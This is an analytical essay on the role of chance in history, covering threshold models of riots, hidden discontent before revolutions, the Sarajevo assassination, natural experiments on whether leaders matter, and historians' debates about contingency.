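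Studies of migrants avoid part of the problem because they compare people who live in the same place but whose families came from different ones. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans from groups that had suffered heavy slave raids were less trusting even after moving elsewhere. This suggests the cause is something parents pass on rather than the place itself. *Persistence a critical review* (2023), which weighs such evidence alongside the statistical objections, finds moderate evidence of long-term effects passed down through families.

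## How single incidents set off riots, revolutions and wars

Institutions are easiest to change in a crisis, and many crises begin with a single incident, such as an arrest or a shot. The incident may determine whether an upheaval happens at all or only when it happens, depending on how many people were ready to react and how soon another incident would have come along.

### A hundred people in a square

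The best-known model of how a riot spreads comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined a hundred people in a square, each of whom joins the riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This number, the person's threshold, varies with how much they want to riot and how much they fear arrest, which becomes less likely as the riot grows.

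Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, one a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

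Everyone in the first crowd is decisive in this way. If the person with threshold 50 had needed 51 others instead, the riot would have stopped at 50 people. But a real crowd will hardly ever have exactly one person at every level, so Granovetter supposed that the 100 people are a random sample from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. In 37 per cent of such samples, nobody has threshold 0 and nobody riots. In another 14 per cent, one person has threshold 0 but nobody has threshold 1, so that person riots alone. In just over half of all crowds, then, at most one person riots.

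In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, Fontanari (2026) calculated how likely riots of each size are in a crowd that always contains one instigator. Everyone else has a threshold, the number of people who must already be rioting before they join, and these thresholds are random and evenly spread. In a crowd of 100, everyone riots only one time in 100. The average is about 12 rioters, but few riots are close to that size. Most involve only one or two people, while about 8 per cent draw in at least half the crowd.

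Large riots are rare in this model because each new recruit must bring in the next. A crowd may contain many people with fairly low thresholds, but the riot still stops at the first gap in thresholds, as Fontanari (2026) explains in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*. A late tram that changes who is in the square could therefore turn a riot of 80 people into one broken window, but far more often it would replace one minor incident with another.

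Luck matters this much only when the mix of thresholds is close to a tipping point. In a very large population, if slightly more people are easily moved than in the even spread, one instigator almost always sets off everybody, and if slightly fewer are, the instigator almost always ends up nearly alone. Granovetter found a similar jump in a model crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve averaging 25. As he widened the spread of thresholds, the number of rioters rose gradually to about 6, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed 12.2.

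Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated random crowds at exactly that tipping point. A quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. They then let people occasionally act against their thresholds, about 3 per cent of the time on average. Every crowd of 100 then rioted, usually within 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early and filled the gap between other people's thresholds. Many small accidents made the outcome more predictable because no single one was essential. The outcome stayed hard to predict in groups of ten, which have fewer chances for such an accident.

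These results describe hypothetical crowds. Researchers can't directly observe people's thresholds, and *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) notes that they have used the model mainly for illustration. The model shows that similar crowds can behave very differently, but not how often real crowds do.

### Discontent that people hide

Thresholds are especially hard to observe where people have reason to conceal their opinions. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes the view a person would express in a secret ballot from the one they express in public. Opposing the government openly is risky while few others do, but pretending to support it is uncomfortable. The people who hate the government most therefore speak out first, and others follow as the opposition appears to grow.

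Granovetter's second crowd shows how suddenly this can happen. It has one open dissident and 99 people who appear loyal. If a rise in the price of bread lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1, all 100 end up in opposition. The day before, an observer could not have distinguished this population from a truly loyal one.

Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who would replace the Shah, privately doubted that the revolution would succeed. That December, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, expected his own generation to die before Russia had its revolution, which began within weeks.

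*Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) is about the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe. At Kuran's request, a polling institute asked East Germans in early 1990 whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Five per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so fast, and 76 per cent said it had completely surprised them.

There had been no mass demonstrations in East Germany since the government crushed a revolt by 500,000 people in June 1953. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) describes how people in Leipzig marched on 13 consecutive Mondays from 25 September 1989. More than 300,000 came on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. The weekly schedule probably helped the marches grow, because people who stayed at home could see how many had gone and reconsider by the following Monday.

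The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp objected to Lohmann's account, partly because surveys in 1990 suggested that the protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. That finding is hard to reconcile with a revolution that nobody expected. But the surveys asked about these expectations after the protesters had won, and people who know how something ended tend to remember having expected it. This bias would inflate Opp's figures, whereas the 76 per cent who said they were surprised did so despite it. The protesters were also a minority, and were probably more hopeful than other people.

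Hindsight misleads historians too. Alexis de Tocqueville called the French Revolution inevitable and denied that chance played any part in its outbreak, although his own research showed that Louis XVI had no idea it was coming. Kuran argues that once a government falls, people reveal grievances they had been hiding, so historians find many causes that nobody could have seen beforehand.

The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Whether a government falls or survives, the outcome can be put down to how much discontent people were hiding. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes a computer simulation of Kuran's account that produced cascades that were rare but sweeping, as revolutions are. That shows the theory is coherent, but opinion data from before a revolution would be much better evidence for it.

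### When a trigger is only a trigger

Some triggers only start an event that was already due, just as a speck of dust can freeze supercooled water that would soon have frozen without it. *Does butterfly affect?* applied this comparison to the First World War, arguing that tension between the great powers mattered far more than the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, since anything could have set the war off.

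The comparison depends on plenty of dust and on the water staying cold. The blogger acknowledged that in a clean room one speck might really be to blame. If somebody is about to carry the pot into a warm kitchen, removing the first speck could mean that the water never freezes.

Suppose each incident independently has a chance p of setting off an upheaval, and n more incidents will come before conditions improve. The chance that at least one sets off an upheaval is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. For supercooled water, p is close to 1 and n is enormous, so the water is practically certain to freeze. For human upheavals, both numbers may be small, so an upheaval may be far from certain.

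Granovetter used this reasoning to interpret a study of American cities by the sociologist Seymour Spilerman. Between 1961 and 1968, the number of racial disorders in a city depended mainly on the size of its black population, and hardly at all on local conditions. Granovetter suggested that larger populations simply had more incidents that could turn into riots. If each incident has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that a city stays calm is 90 per cent with one incident, 35 per cent with ten and about half of one per cent with 50. In a city with 50 incidents, a single arrest could determine which night a riot starts, but it would almost certainly not determine whether a riot happens.

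The weather can also act as a trigger. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the Tsarina dismissed the strikers in the capital as hooligans and wrote that in very cold weather they would probably all stay at home. If she was right, a disturbance as small as a sneeze a month earlier could have changed the weather and kept the crowds indoors that week. But Russia would still have been short of bread and losing a war when the weather warmed, so the cold would more likely have postponed the revolution than prevented it.

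### Mohamed Bouazizi

On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a 26-year-old street vendor in the Tunisian town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests began there the same day and spread across the country. He died on 4 January 2011, and ten days later President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled after 23 years in power.

Similar incidents in Tunisia had not set off a national revolt. In March 2010 another street vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, set himself on fire in the coastal city of Monastir after a dispute with the local authorities. In 2008 people in the mining region around Gafsa protested for about six months over unfair hiring before the police suppressed the protests.

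Part of the difference may have been luck. Bouazizi's relatives protested outside the governor's office, a cousin filmed them, and Al Jazeera broadcast the footage. A false story also spread that Bouazizi, who hadn't finished secondary school, was an unemployed graduate, and many young Tunisians with degrees and no jobs identified with him. If the cousin's phone battery had been flat, people elsewhere might have heard much less about that first day.

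Tunisia's earlier protests suggest that another incident would have set off a revolt within a year or two, but not that the revolt would have succeeded. Neighbouring Algeria had riots over food prices in January 2011, and several people there set themselves on fire that month. The government lowered food prices and survived, and President Abdelaziz Bouteflika stayed in office until mass protests forced him out in 2019. Tunisia differed in many ways, including its strong national trade union and an army unwilling to save the president, but Algeria shows that a discontented country can go for years without a successful revolt.

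Without Bouazizi's death, Tunisians would probably still have overthrown Ben Ali, but perhaps several years later. In Egypt, his death may have decided more than the timing. Police in Alexandria beat a young man, Khaled Said, to death in June 2010. Hundreds of thousands of people followed a Facebook page in his memory, but the government stayed in power. Eleven days after Ben Ali fled, activists linked to that page helped to launch the protests that removed President Hosni Mubarak. Ben Ali's fall had shown everybody in Egypt at once that a president could be overthrown, which another beating in Alexandria could not have done.

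Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, observed that cascade models had become one of the strongest influences on debate about these uprisings. The models easily fit both Tunisia and Algeria. A tiny difference in thresholds could explain why Tunisia's president fell and Algeria's did not, but so could the union and the army, and the models alone give no way to choose between these explanations.

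### Sarajevo, 28 June 1914

Franz Ferdinand's death depended on a series of accidents. Several conspirators waited along his route through Sarajevo that morning. One of them threw a bomb, which bounced off the archduke's car and exploded under the next one. He went on to the town hall and then decided to visit a wounded officer in hospital. Nobody told his driver about the new route, so the car took a wrong turning. It stopped to back up near where another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, happened to be standing. Princip shot the archduke and his wife, Sophie.

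In *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asks what would have happened if the driver had kept going or the pistol had jammed. The Washington Times (2014) reports that he sketches two histories in which the archduke survives, one better than ours, with no world war, and one worse.

The Washington Free Beacon's *War and Responsibility* argues the opposite, that the assassination was only a pretext for Germany and Austria-Hungary, which wanted a war and deliberately blocked a diplomatic settlement. If so, they could have found another pretext. In 1965 the American official McGeorge Bundy said much the same about an attack at Pleiku in Vietnam, after which the United States began sustained bombing of the North. He said Pleikus were like streetcars, because if you miss one, another comes along.

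*Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, a collection of essays edited by Goertz and Levy (2005), brings the two camps together. In it, the historian Paul Schroeder argues that the First World War was unavoidable, because the powers could have prevented it only by cooperating to protect Austria-Hungary's position, and by 1914 they no longer cooperated in that way. William Thompson emphasises the growing web of rivalries between the powers, which made a local quarrel more likely to spread.

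Lebow argues that even many underlying causes may be a poor guide to how probable an outcome was. Stephen Yellin quotes him as writing that leaders and events come together "always [as] a matter of chance, never of necessity". That is too strong as a general rule, since many underlying causes do raise the odds of a war. His argument about the assassination of Franz Ferdinand is better. The archduke had been the most powerful opponent of war with Serbia in Vienna, where the chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had called for one about 25 times in 1913 alone. Princip's shots gave Austria-Hungary a reason for war and also removed the man most likely to stop it, which few other incidents could have done.

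Earlier violence in the region supports Lebow's point. In 1910 a young Bosnian Serb, Bogdan Žerajić, shot at the Austrian governor in Sarajevo, missed and killed himself. In 1912 a student tried to kill the governor of Croatia and shot dead an official instead. Neither attack led to an international crisis. (Statistical comparisons of assassinations that succeeded and failed can estimate their average effect, but not the effect of this one.)

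The great powers had also come through five larger confrontations without a general war. They clashed over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1908, and over the Balkan Wars in 1912. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum demanding that it withdraw its troops from Albania, and Serbia gave way.

There was a crisis about every 18 months. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a chance from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. By this rough calculation, five crises without war imply a 1 in 7 chance that the next one brings war. Including 1914 raises the estimate to 1 in 4, which is probably too high, since people study this period precisely because war broke out.

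| Chance that a crisis brings general war | Chance of war within two more crises (about 3 years) | Within six more crises (about 9 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 27% | 60% |
| 1 in 4 | 44% | 82% |

By these figures, if the archduke had lived, peace would more likely than not have lasted until 1917, but probably not until 1923. Both sides can therefore find support in the same five crises. The table assumes that the danger stayed constant, though, and the historians mainly disagree about whether it did.

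Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards Germany, and expected to finish by about 1917. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia was ready. Several German generals concluded that if war was coming, it had better come soon, so the risk may have been highest between 1914 and 1917. Lebow's side can argue that the generals would have become more cautious once the plan was hopeless. Each earlier crisis had also made it harder for the loser to back down again. A Heritage Foundation review of Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* describes powers that were wide awake in 1914 and still found war extremely difficult to avoid.

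The steps from Sarajevo to a general war give more reason to doubt that the war was bound to happen that summer. As History News Network's *The Sarajevo Syndrome* recounts, Austria-Hungary made severe demands, Serbia rejected them, Russia mobilised in Serbia's support, and Germany declared war on Russia and then France. Governments could have chosen differently at each stage, though they had little time after Austria-Hungary made its demands. Those came almost four weeks after the assassination, and the remaining steps took less than two. One reader of *Does butterfly affect?* thought that such a traceable chain shows the assassination was not a butterfly effect. The reader is right about the assassination, which made war more likely in a way that people could see at the time, but not about the wrong turning, which nobody could have recognised as dangerous.

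Suppose a sneeze the evening before had randomly changed that morning's chance events, and the archduke would have survived in, at a guess, four reruns out of five. The sneeze would then have had an 80 per cent chance of preventing the war that began that summer, assuming no other crisis came in time. Based on the figures in the table, its chance of preventing any general war before 1923 would have been between about 14 and 32 per cent.

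## What changes when a leader dies by chance

Part of the dispute over Sarajevo is whether anyone else in Vienna would have opposed the war as strongly as Franz Ferdinand had. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov argued more generally, in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), that when a powerful person dies early, somebody else does much the same work, because a society's needs create the role and several people are usually able to fill it.

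If a falling brick had killed Robespierre, the best-known radical of the French Revolution, in January 1793, Plekhanov thought that his party would probably still have defeated its rivals, the Girondins, and would certainly have lost power, though perhaps some months earlier or later. Similarly, if a bullet had killed Napoleon at the Battle of Arcole in 1796, another general might have taken his place. By 1799 the French middle class wanted order, and the politician Emmanuel Sieyès was looking for a general, a "good sword", to impose it. His first choice, Barthélemy Joubert, died in battle that August, and other names came up before Napoleon's. Napoleon was himself a replacement, which supports Plekhanov's argument.

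Plekhanov thought Napoleon seems irreplaceable because of an optical illusion. Once Napoleon held the position, no other general could show what he would have done with it, so people credit Napoleon with the power of the social forces that raised him. This is a good point, but for the same reason nobody can check how the other generals would have ruled.

He also conceded that another general might have been more peaceful, and that the Bourbon kings would then never have returned to France. He claimed only that individuals change particular features of events, not their general trend. This is hard to test because it depends on what counts as a particular feature. France might well have ended up with a similar government without Napoleon's conquests, but life would have been noticeably different for most Europeans of the time.

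After the murder of Abraham Lincoln, Benjamin Disraeli, a future British prime minister, made the bolder claim that "Assassination has never changed the history of the world." He said this in the House of Commons on 1 May 1865, according to Hansard, the official record of debates in the British Parliament. He was trying to calm an alarmed public, so he may not have meant it as a theory. His examples were Julius Caesar, the Prince of Orange and Henry IV of France. The first two support his argument fairly well, since Caesar's killers failed to save the Roman republic and the Dutch revolt continued after the death of its leader, William of Orange. Henry IV is a poor example, because his death in 1610 came as he was preparing a campaign against the Habsburgs, who ruled Spain and Austria, and his widow, ruling for their eight-year-old son, soon made a marriage alliance with Spain.

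### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Countries whose leaders are assassinated are often in trouble already, so comparing them with peaceful countries would make the assassination look like the cause of the trouble. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) by comparing assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Whether a bullet hits the heart or passes a few centimetres to one side is largely luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be alike on average.

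Jones and Olken found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They concentrated on the 251 serious ones, in which the attacker used the weapon, for instance by firing a gun or setting off a bomb. Of these, 59 killed the leader. Leaving out the 47 in which the weapon wasn't used makes the comparison between successful and failed attempts fairer, because a government's strength may affect whether the police uncover a plot, but has much less effect on whether a shot misses.

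A transition to democracy was an estimated 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt on an autocrat failed, and the change tended to last. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no comparable effect.

The 13 points also give a minimum for how often luck decided whether a transition happened. Imagine 100 autocracies in which the assassin succeeds, and the same 100 in which the assassin fails. If the two sets differ by 13 transitions, luck decided the outcome in at least 13 countries. The true number could be much higher, because some deaths may have prevented transitions, and in the average those cases cancel out transitions that other deaths caused.

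Whether an assassination attempt succeeds may not be pure luck, though. Army officers probably shoot better than students, and they are better placed to change the regime afterwards, so successful attempts may more often come from people who could have changed it anyway. The numbers are also small. If 40 of the 59 dead leaders were autocrats, 13 points would amount to about five extra transitions in 130 years.

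The result for democratic leaders doesn't show that Disraeli was right about Lincoln. Jones and Olken measured changes in political institutions and armed conflict, and a leader can do a great deal without affecting either. Lincoln's vice president, Andrew Johnson, succeeded him within hours, as the constitution provided. Johnson vetoed the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave citizenship to people freed from slavery, and Congress passed it over his veto. Lincoln would probably have signed it.

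In countries already fighting a small-scale conflict, the leader's death tended to make the fighting worse, but there was some weaker evidence that it shortened intense wars. It is therefore hard to say whether killing a leader generally brings peace closer.

Jones and Olken also found that the effects of successes and failures roughly offset each other on average. A failed attempt presumably gives an autocrat a reason, or an excuse, to arrest opponents. If the two effects cancel exactly, and 59 of every 251 attempts on autocrats succeed, then a death raises the chance of a democratic transition by about 10 points and a failure lowers it by about 3. Someone who knew only that an attempt was coming would then have no reason to revise the odds of democracy, yet its outcome could change the country's government for decades.

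A gust of wind can decide whether an assassin's bullet hits or misses. Leaders died in 59 of 251 serious attempts, or about 24 per cent. If p is that death rate, there is a 2p(1−p), or 36 per cent, chance that redrawing random factors such as the wind would change whether the leader survives a serious attempt.

### Leaders who died of natural causes

A leader's heart attack has little to do with the state of the economy, whereas an assassin can choose to strike when the country is in crisis. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore used deaths from illness and accidents to find out whether leaders affect economic growth. Their data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, a period in which 77 leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Of these deaths, 57 had usable growth figures before and after and were not too close to another leader's death. For each of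 the 57, they compared average growth over the five years before the year of the death with average growth over the five years after it.

Jones and Olken tested whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction, after a leader died. The average of the 57 changes would not reveal whether leaders matter, because faster growth after a bad leader's death would cancel slower growth after a good leader's death. The changes did cancel, averaging −0.1 percentage points a year.

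Growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 points from one year to the next. A five-year average then varies by 6/√5, or about 2.7 points, and the difference between two such averages varies by about 3.8 points, even if leaders make no difference. Around the 57 deaths, the variance of this difference was 31 per cent larger, so the typical difference was about 4.3 points. Variances add, so the change of leader must have contributed √(4.3² − 3.8²), or roughly 2.1 points. That is the typical gap between two leaders picked at random. Dividing it by √2 gives the typical distance of one leader from the average, about 1.5 points a year. A country that grows 1.5 points a year faster than it otherwise would is 16 per cent richer after ten years.

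| Leaders who died | Number of deaths | Variance of the change in growth, relative to chance | Implied effect of a typical difference in leader quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 1.5 points a year |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2.1 points a year |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | none detected |

(The other six leaders had no usable rating as autocrats or democrats.)

The evidence for the overall effect is moderate. If leaders made no difference, one of the two tests would give a result this strong about 6 times in 100, and the other, which ranks the change after each death against changes in the same country in other years, about 2 times in 100. Jones and Olken also repeated the tests as if every leader had died five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual.

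This design tests Plekhanov's argument fairly directly, because it compares leaders with the people who replaced them. If replacements always did much the same as their predecessors, growth would change no more after a death than at any other time. That seems roughly true in democracies, although 22 deaths are too few to rule out a modest effect. In autocracies, growth did change more after a death. The effect was strong where there were no political parties and undetectable where there were, but with only nine deaths in the first group and 15 in the second, this difference is little more than suggestive.

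Plekhanov had partly allowed for this. His example was Louis XV, whose mistress, Madame de Pompadour, kept an incompetent general, the Prince de Soubise, in his post during the Seven Years' War. French society had no means of stopping her. Plekhanov remarked that the same weakness for women in the king's cook would have had no historical significance. His view that a society's organisation determines how far a ruler's character matters fits the finding on autocrats well. The finding is harder to reconcile with his view that the ruler's replacement will follow the same general trend.

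The test also can't distinguish a leader who has no influence from one whose successor is very similar. A ruling party that always picks the same kind of person might produce a long run of powerful leaders whose deaths change nothing. So the test measures how replaceable leaders are rather than how powerful they are.

In some countries, growth rose sharply after a leader died. China's income per person grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent after he died in 1976. In Mozambique, where Samora Machel had nationalised private land, average income fell by 7.7 per cent a year under his rule and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. But Jones and Olken accept that any single case may be a coincidence. Machel's government was fighting an insurgency, for instance, and the peace that followed might have come even if he had lived.

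### Telling good leaders from lucky ones

William Easterly and Steven Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, found that even if leaders affect growth, it is usually hard to tell which ones were good for it. They estimated the contribution of every national leader since 1950 with enough data, assuming that leaders vary about as much as Jones and Olken had found. Of about 650 leaders who served at least three years, only about 45 had an effect that they could distinguish from zero.

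Growth is noisy and most leaders don't serve long. In their simulations, Easterly and Pennings assume that leaders' effects on annual growth typically differ by 1.5 percentage points, that countries' long-run growth rates differ by 1 point, and that chance moves growth by 5 points in any one year. Over five years in office, chance still moves average growth by 5/√5, or about 2.2 points. The variance of a leader's average growth rate is 1.5² from the leader, 1² from the country and 2.2² from chance, so only about 27 per cent comes from the leader. Chance averages out more over a longer tenure, but it becomes harder to separate the leader's effect from the country's.

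The average growth rate under a leader, the measure most people would use, was so misleading that assuming all leaders were equally good gave more accurate estimates. The best method Easterly and Pennings found shrinks a leader's apparent effect by a factor of about six. By that method, the largest positive effect belonged to Seretse Khama, the widely admired first president of Botswana. More surprisingly, the most clearly negative one belonged to Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general who overthrew Haiti's elected president and provoked crippling foreign sanctions.

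They also found that leaders varied more in autocracies, but growth there was much noisier, so autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have effects that could be distinguished from chance. The journal version, *Leader value added* (2025), concludes slightly more cautiously that they were not much more likely to. This limits what anyone can learn from growth figures, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding that autocrats matter. It is still a good reason to distrust the common argument that a particular strongman deserves the credit for an economic boom.

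Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested for leader effects without relying on deaths. They shuffled the order of leaders in each country many times, kept the length of each leader's service the same, and measured how often the shuffled order fitted the growth figures better than the real one. Suppose that leader A serves for two years, then leader B for one, and that growth is 5, 5 and 2 per cent. The change of leader matches the change in growth exactly. If B had served first, A would have had one year at 5 per cent and one at 2, and the fit would be worse. Shuffling keeps the noise and the long booms and slumps in the data, so only a real difference between leaders should make the true order fit unusually well.

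Berry and Fowler found strong evidence that national leaders influence their economies, and more so in autocracies. With the same test, they found that US governors affect public spending and crime but not their states' overall prosperity, and they found little sign that chief executives affect their firms' performance. Sports coaches had the largest effects. The method can go wrong if voters or plotters remove leaders after bad years, because results would then seem to depend on the leader even if leaders had no effect. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, this bias was small.

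Two quite different methods therefore lead to the same conclusions, that national leaders affect growth and that autocrats probably affect it more. Neither shows that a leader can change a country's growth by much more than a few percentage points a year, and the effect of luck in any given year is larger.

### Fog in Munich and a turned head in Butler

On 8 November 1939 Adolf Hitler spoke at the Bürgerbräukeller, a beer hall in Munich, as he usually did on the anniversary of his failed 1923 coup. Georg Elser, a carpenter who opposed the Nazis, had spent many nights hollowing out a pillar behind the platform and hidden a time bomb in it. Fog threatened to stop Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he arranged to go by train, started his speech half an hour early and cut it short. He left at about 9:07 p.m. The bomb exploded at 9:20 and killed eight people.

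A small disturbance could change whether there is fog a month later. On a clear night Hitler would probably still have been in the hall when the bomb exploded at 9:20, so a sneeze in early October may have decided whether he lived, though nobody could have planned it.

It is much harder to say what Hitler's death would have changed. Germany was already at war with Britain and France, and he had named Hermann Göring as his successor two months earlier. Göring had tried to avoid a war with Britain and might have sought peace, but he was also a committed Nazi who in 1941 authorised preparations for the murder of Europe's Jews. The 13-point average from the assassination study doesn't help much, because few of the autocracies in it were fighting a war on that scale, and an average doesn't show which countries would have changed. Different children would have been born whether or not German policy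 changed, but that doesn't tell us whether Germany would have invaded the Soviet Union.

On 13 July 2024 Donald Trump was speaking at an election rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, when Thomas Crooks fired eight shots from a nearby roof. Trump had just turned his head towards a chart of immigration figures, and a bullet or a fragment of one hit his right ear. The shots killed a spectator, Corey Comperatore, and badly wounded two others. If Trump had sneezed at that moment, his head could have moved far enough to change the result immediately.

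Trump's narrow escape doesn't show how likely he was to survive, because every assassination attempt that gets as far as a shot succeeds or fails by centimetres. If the attack was typical of the 251 that Jones and Olken studied, he would have died in about one in four reruns. But Trump was a candidate, not a leader in office, so we can't infer much from their results about what would have followed his death.

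Trump's victory that November doesn't show that the shooting helped him win. His opponent, President Joe Biden, withdrew eight days after the shooting, and the effects of the two events are nearly impossible to separate in the polls. If Trump had died, the Republican convention, which opened two days after the shooting, would have had to choose someone else. Plekhanov would presumably have expected the same discontent over prices to carry that candidate to victory too, and he might have been right. But the tariffs that shook share prices in April 2025 would have been less likely, because few other leading Republicans wanted tariffs on that scale.

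## Which developments would have come anyway, and how far ahead they can be forecast

Whether another Republican would have won in Trump's place is a small example of an old disagreement among historians. Some think large developments, such as the fall of an empire or the invention of the steam engine, come sooner or later whatever happens to particular people. Others think accidents decide many of them. Nobody can rerun history, but two kinds of evidence help. If several people made the same discovery independently, losing any one of them would have changed little. And if somebody correctly forecast an outcome decades ahead, without knowing about the small events in between, those events probably didn't matter much to it.

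### Cleopatra's nose

The French philosopher Blaise Pascal wrote in the seventeenth century that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, the face of the whole world would have changed. The idea is that Mark Antony's passion for her cost him the Battle of Actium in 31 BC and left Rome to the future emperor Augustus. In 1916 J. B. Bury, professor of modern history at Cambridge, published an essay on chance titled "Cleopatra's Nose".

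Bury used "contingency" to mean a collision of independent chains of causes, not an event without a cause. Cleopatra's looks came from her ancestry and Roman politics had its own causes, and the two were unrelated until they met. His purest example was a meteorite killing Napoleon early in his career. But Huxley (1976), in *The Historical Scholarship of John Bagnell Bury*, reports that Bury described himself as a determinist on some days and an indeterminist on others. Bury's 1916 essay also suggests that chance would lose some of its power as civilisation advanced.

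The best-known reply came from the historian E. H. Carr, who thought that historians should leave accidents out of their explanations. In *What Is History?* (1961), he accepted that accidents had changed the course of history, such as the pet monkey's bite that killed King Alexander of Greece in 1920. Winston Churchill later remarked that a quarter of a million people had died of that bite, because of the war that followed. Carr also rejected Marx's suggestion that accidents balance out, since he saw no reason why another accident should make up for Lenin's early death.

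Carr illustrated this with a road death. Jones, who has drunk too much, is driving a car with bad brakes. At a blind corner he kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Robinson would have lived if he hadn't smoked, yet nobody would try to make roads safer by discouraging smoking. Stricter rules on drink, better brakes and a safer corner might all help. Carr concluded that the "real" causes are the ones that also apply to other cases, because we can learn only from those.

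Robinson's trip to buy cigarettes changed the result, while the drink, the brakes and the corner raised the odds of a crash. So the two historians hardly disagree about what happened. Carr's rule concerns which causes are useful to know, and it suits road safety better than history. *The Two Faces of E.H. Carr* objects that a cause can matter even if it has no bearing on policy, and adds that Carr gave accident more weight in his later thinking. *History and Causality. Notorious E. H. Carr* reports the philosopher Michael Oakeshott's complaint that Carr had decided in advance what order history must have.

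Leaving out accidents also misrepresents how likely events were. If Franz Ferdinand would have survived in four out of five reruns of the morning he was shot in Sarajevo, a history that lists only alliances and rivalries makes a war in the summer of 1914 look far more likely than it was.

### Systems without slack

The political scientist Brian Klaas agrees with Bury. *Your entire existence is a fluke* (Cunliffe, 2024) is an interview with Klaas about his book *Fluke*, in which he argues that social scientists are wrong to dismiss small accidents as noise. He came to this view partly through fieldwork in Zambia, where rebel soldiers in 1997 tried to seize a general and make him announce a coup on national radio. The general escaped when the cloth of his trousers slipped through a soldier's fingers, and Klaas thinks the government survived by a split second.

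The rebels went on air without the general, and loyal troops retook the radio station within hours. It is hard to know whether other units would have joined the coup if they had heard a general's voice.

Another of his examples concerns Henry Stimson, who visited Kyoto as a tourist in 1926. As US secretary of war in 1945, he made sure the atomic bomb fell on a different city. The visit shifted the odds, since someone who has enjoyed a city is more likely to spare it. It may have saved some 100,000 people in Kyoto, but the United States would have used the bomb anyway.

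Klaas also cites the *Ever Given*, the container ship that a gust of wind turned sideways in the Suez Canal in 2021. He puts the damage at 54 billion dollars. That is probably much too high, because it is close to the total value of the goods that the ship delayed for six days, and most of those goods eventually arrived. He blames the damage on a world economy so efficient that it has no slack.

The point about slack is the strongest part of his argument. It is also a reply to Carr, though Carr quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu making a similar point. Montesquieu wrote that if a single battle ruined a state, some general cause had made that possible. It is more useful to know that much trade depends on one narrow canal than to study one gust of wind. Likewise, "monkeys bite kings" is a useless generalisation, but a country whose foreign policy depends on one man's health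 is exposed to anything that might kill him.

Klaas calls today's world the most "fluke-prone" ever, the opposite of what Bury expected. They may each be right about different kinds of accident. A failed harvest in one valley used to mean famine there, but now the valley can buy grain from elsewhere. The same trade also lets a blocked canal stop factories thousands of miles away.

### Leaves in a storm

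The sociologist Randall Collins thinks that most supposed turning points are illusions. *The Uses of Counter-Factual History* (Collins, 2004) cites a count of 500 books about turning points. Wars and battles are the subject of 32 per cent, close elections and political decisions of 25 per cent, individual or religious leaders of 26 per cent, and technologies of only 7 per cent. Hardly anybody claims that there would be no modern economy without Henry Ford, and Collins suggests this is because we know about his many rivals. If so, battles look decisive partly because people know less about what would have happened otherwise.

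Collins compares history to leaves in autumn. If one storm doesn't bring them down, the next few will. In AD 9 German tribes destroyed a Roman army in the Teutoburg Forest, and popular accounts say this kept Rome from absorbing Germany. Collins argues that if Rome had won that battle, it would have lost another one elsewhere or a few decades later, because it was already fighting far from home, where armies cost more and opponents are relatively stronger.

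He estimates from a survey of changes in political boundaries that pressures of this kind need 30 to 50 years to take effect. Until then, events can take any course. A German victory over Britain in 1940 might have shaped the world until about 1980, but after that the world would have come to resemble the one we know. He calls such events pseudo-turning points because they change names, dates and places but not the kinds of structures that result.

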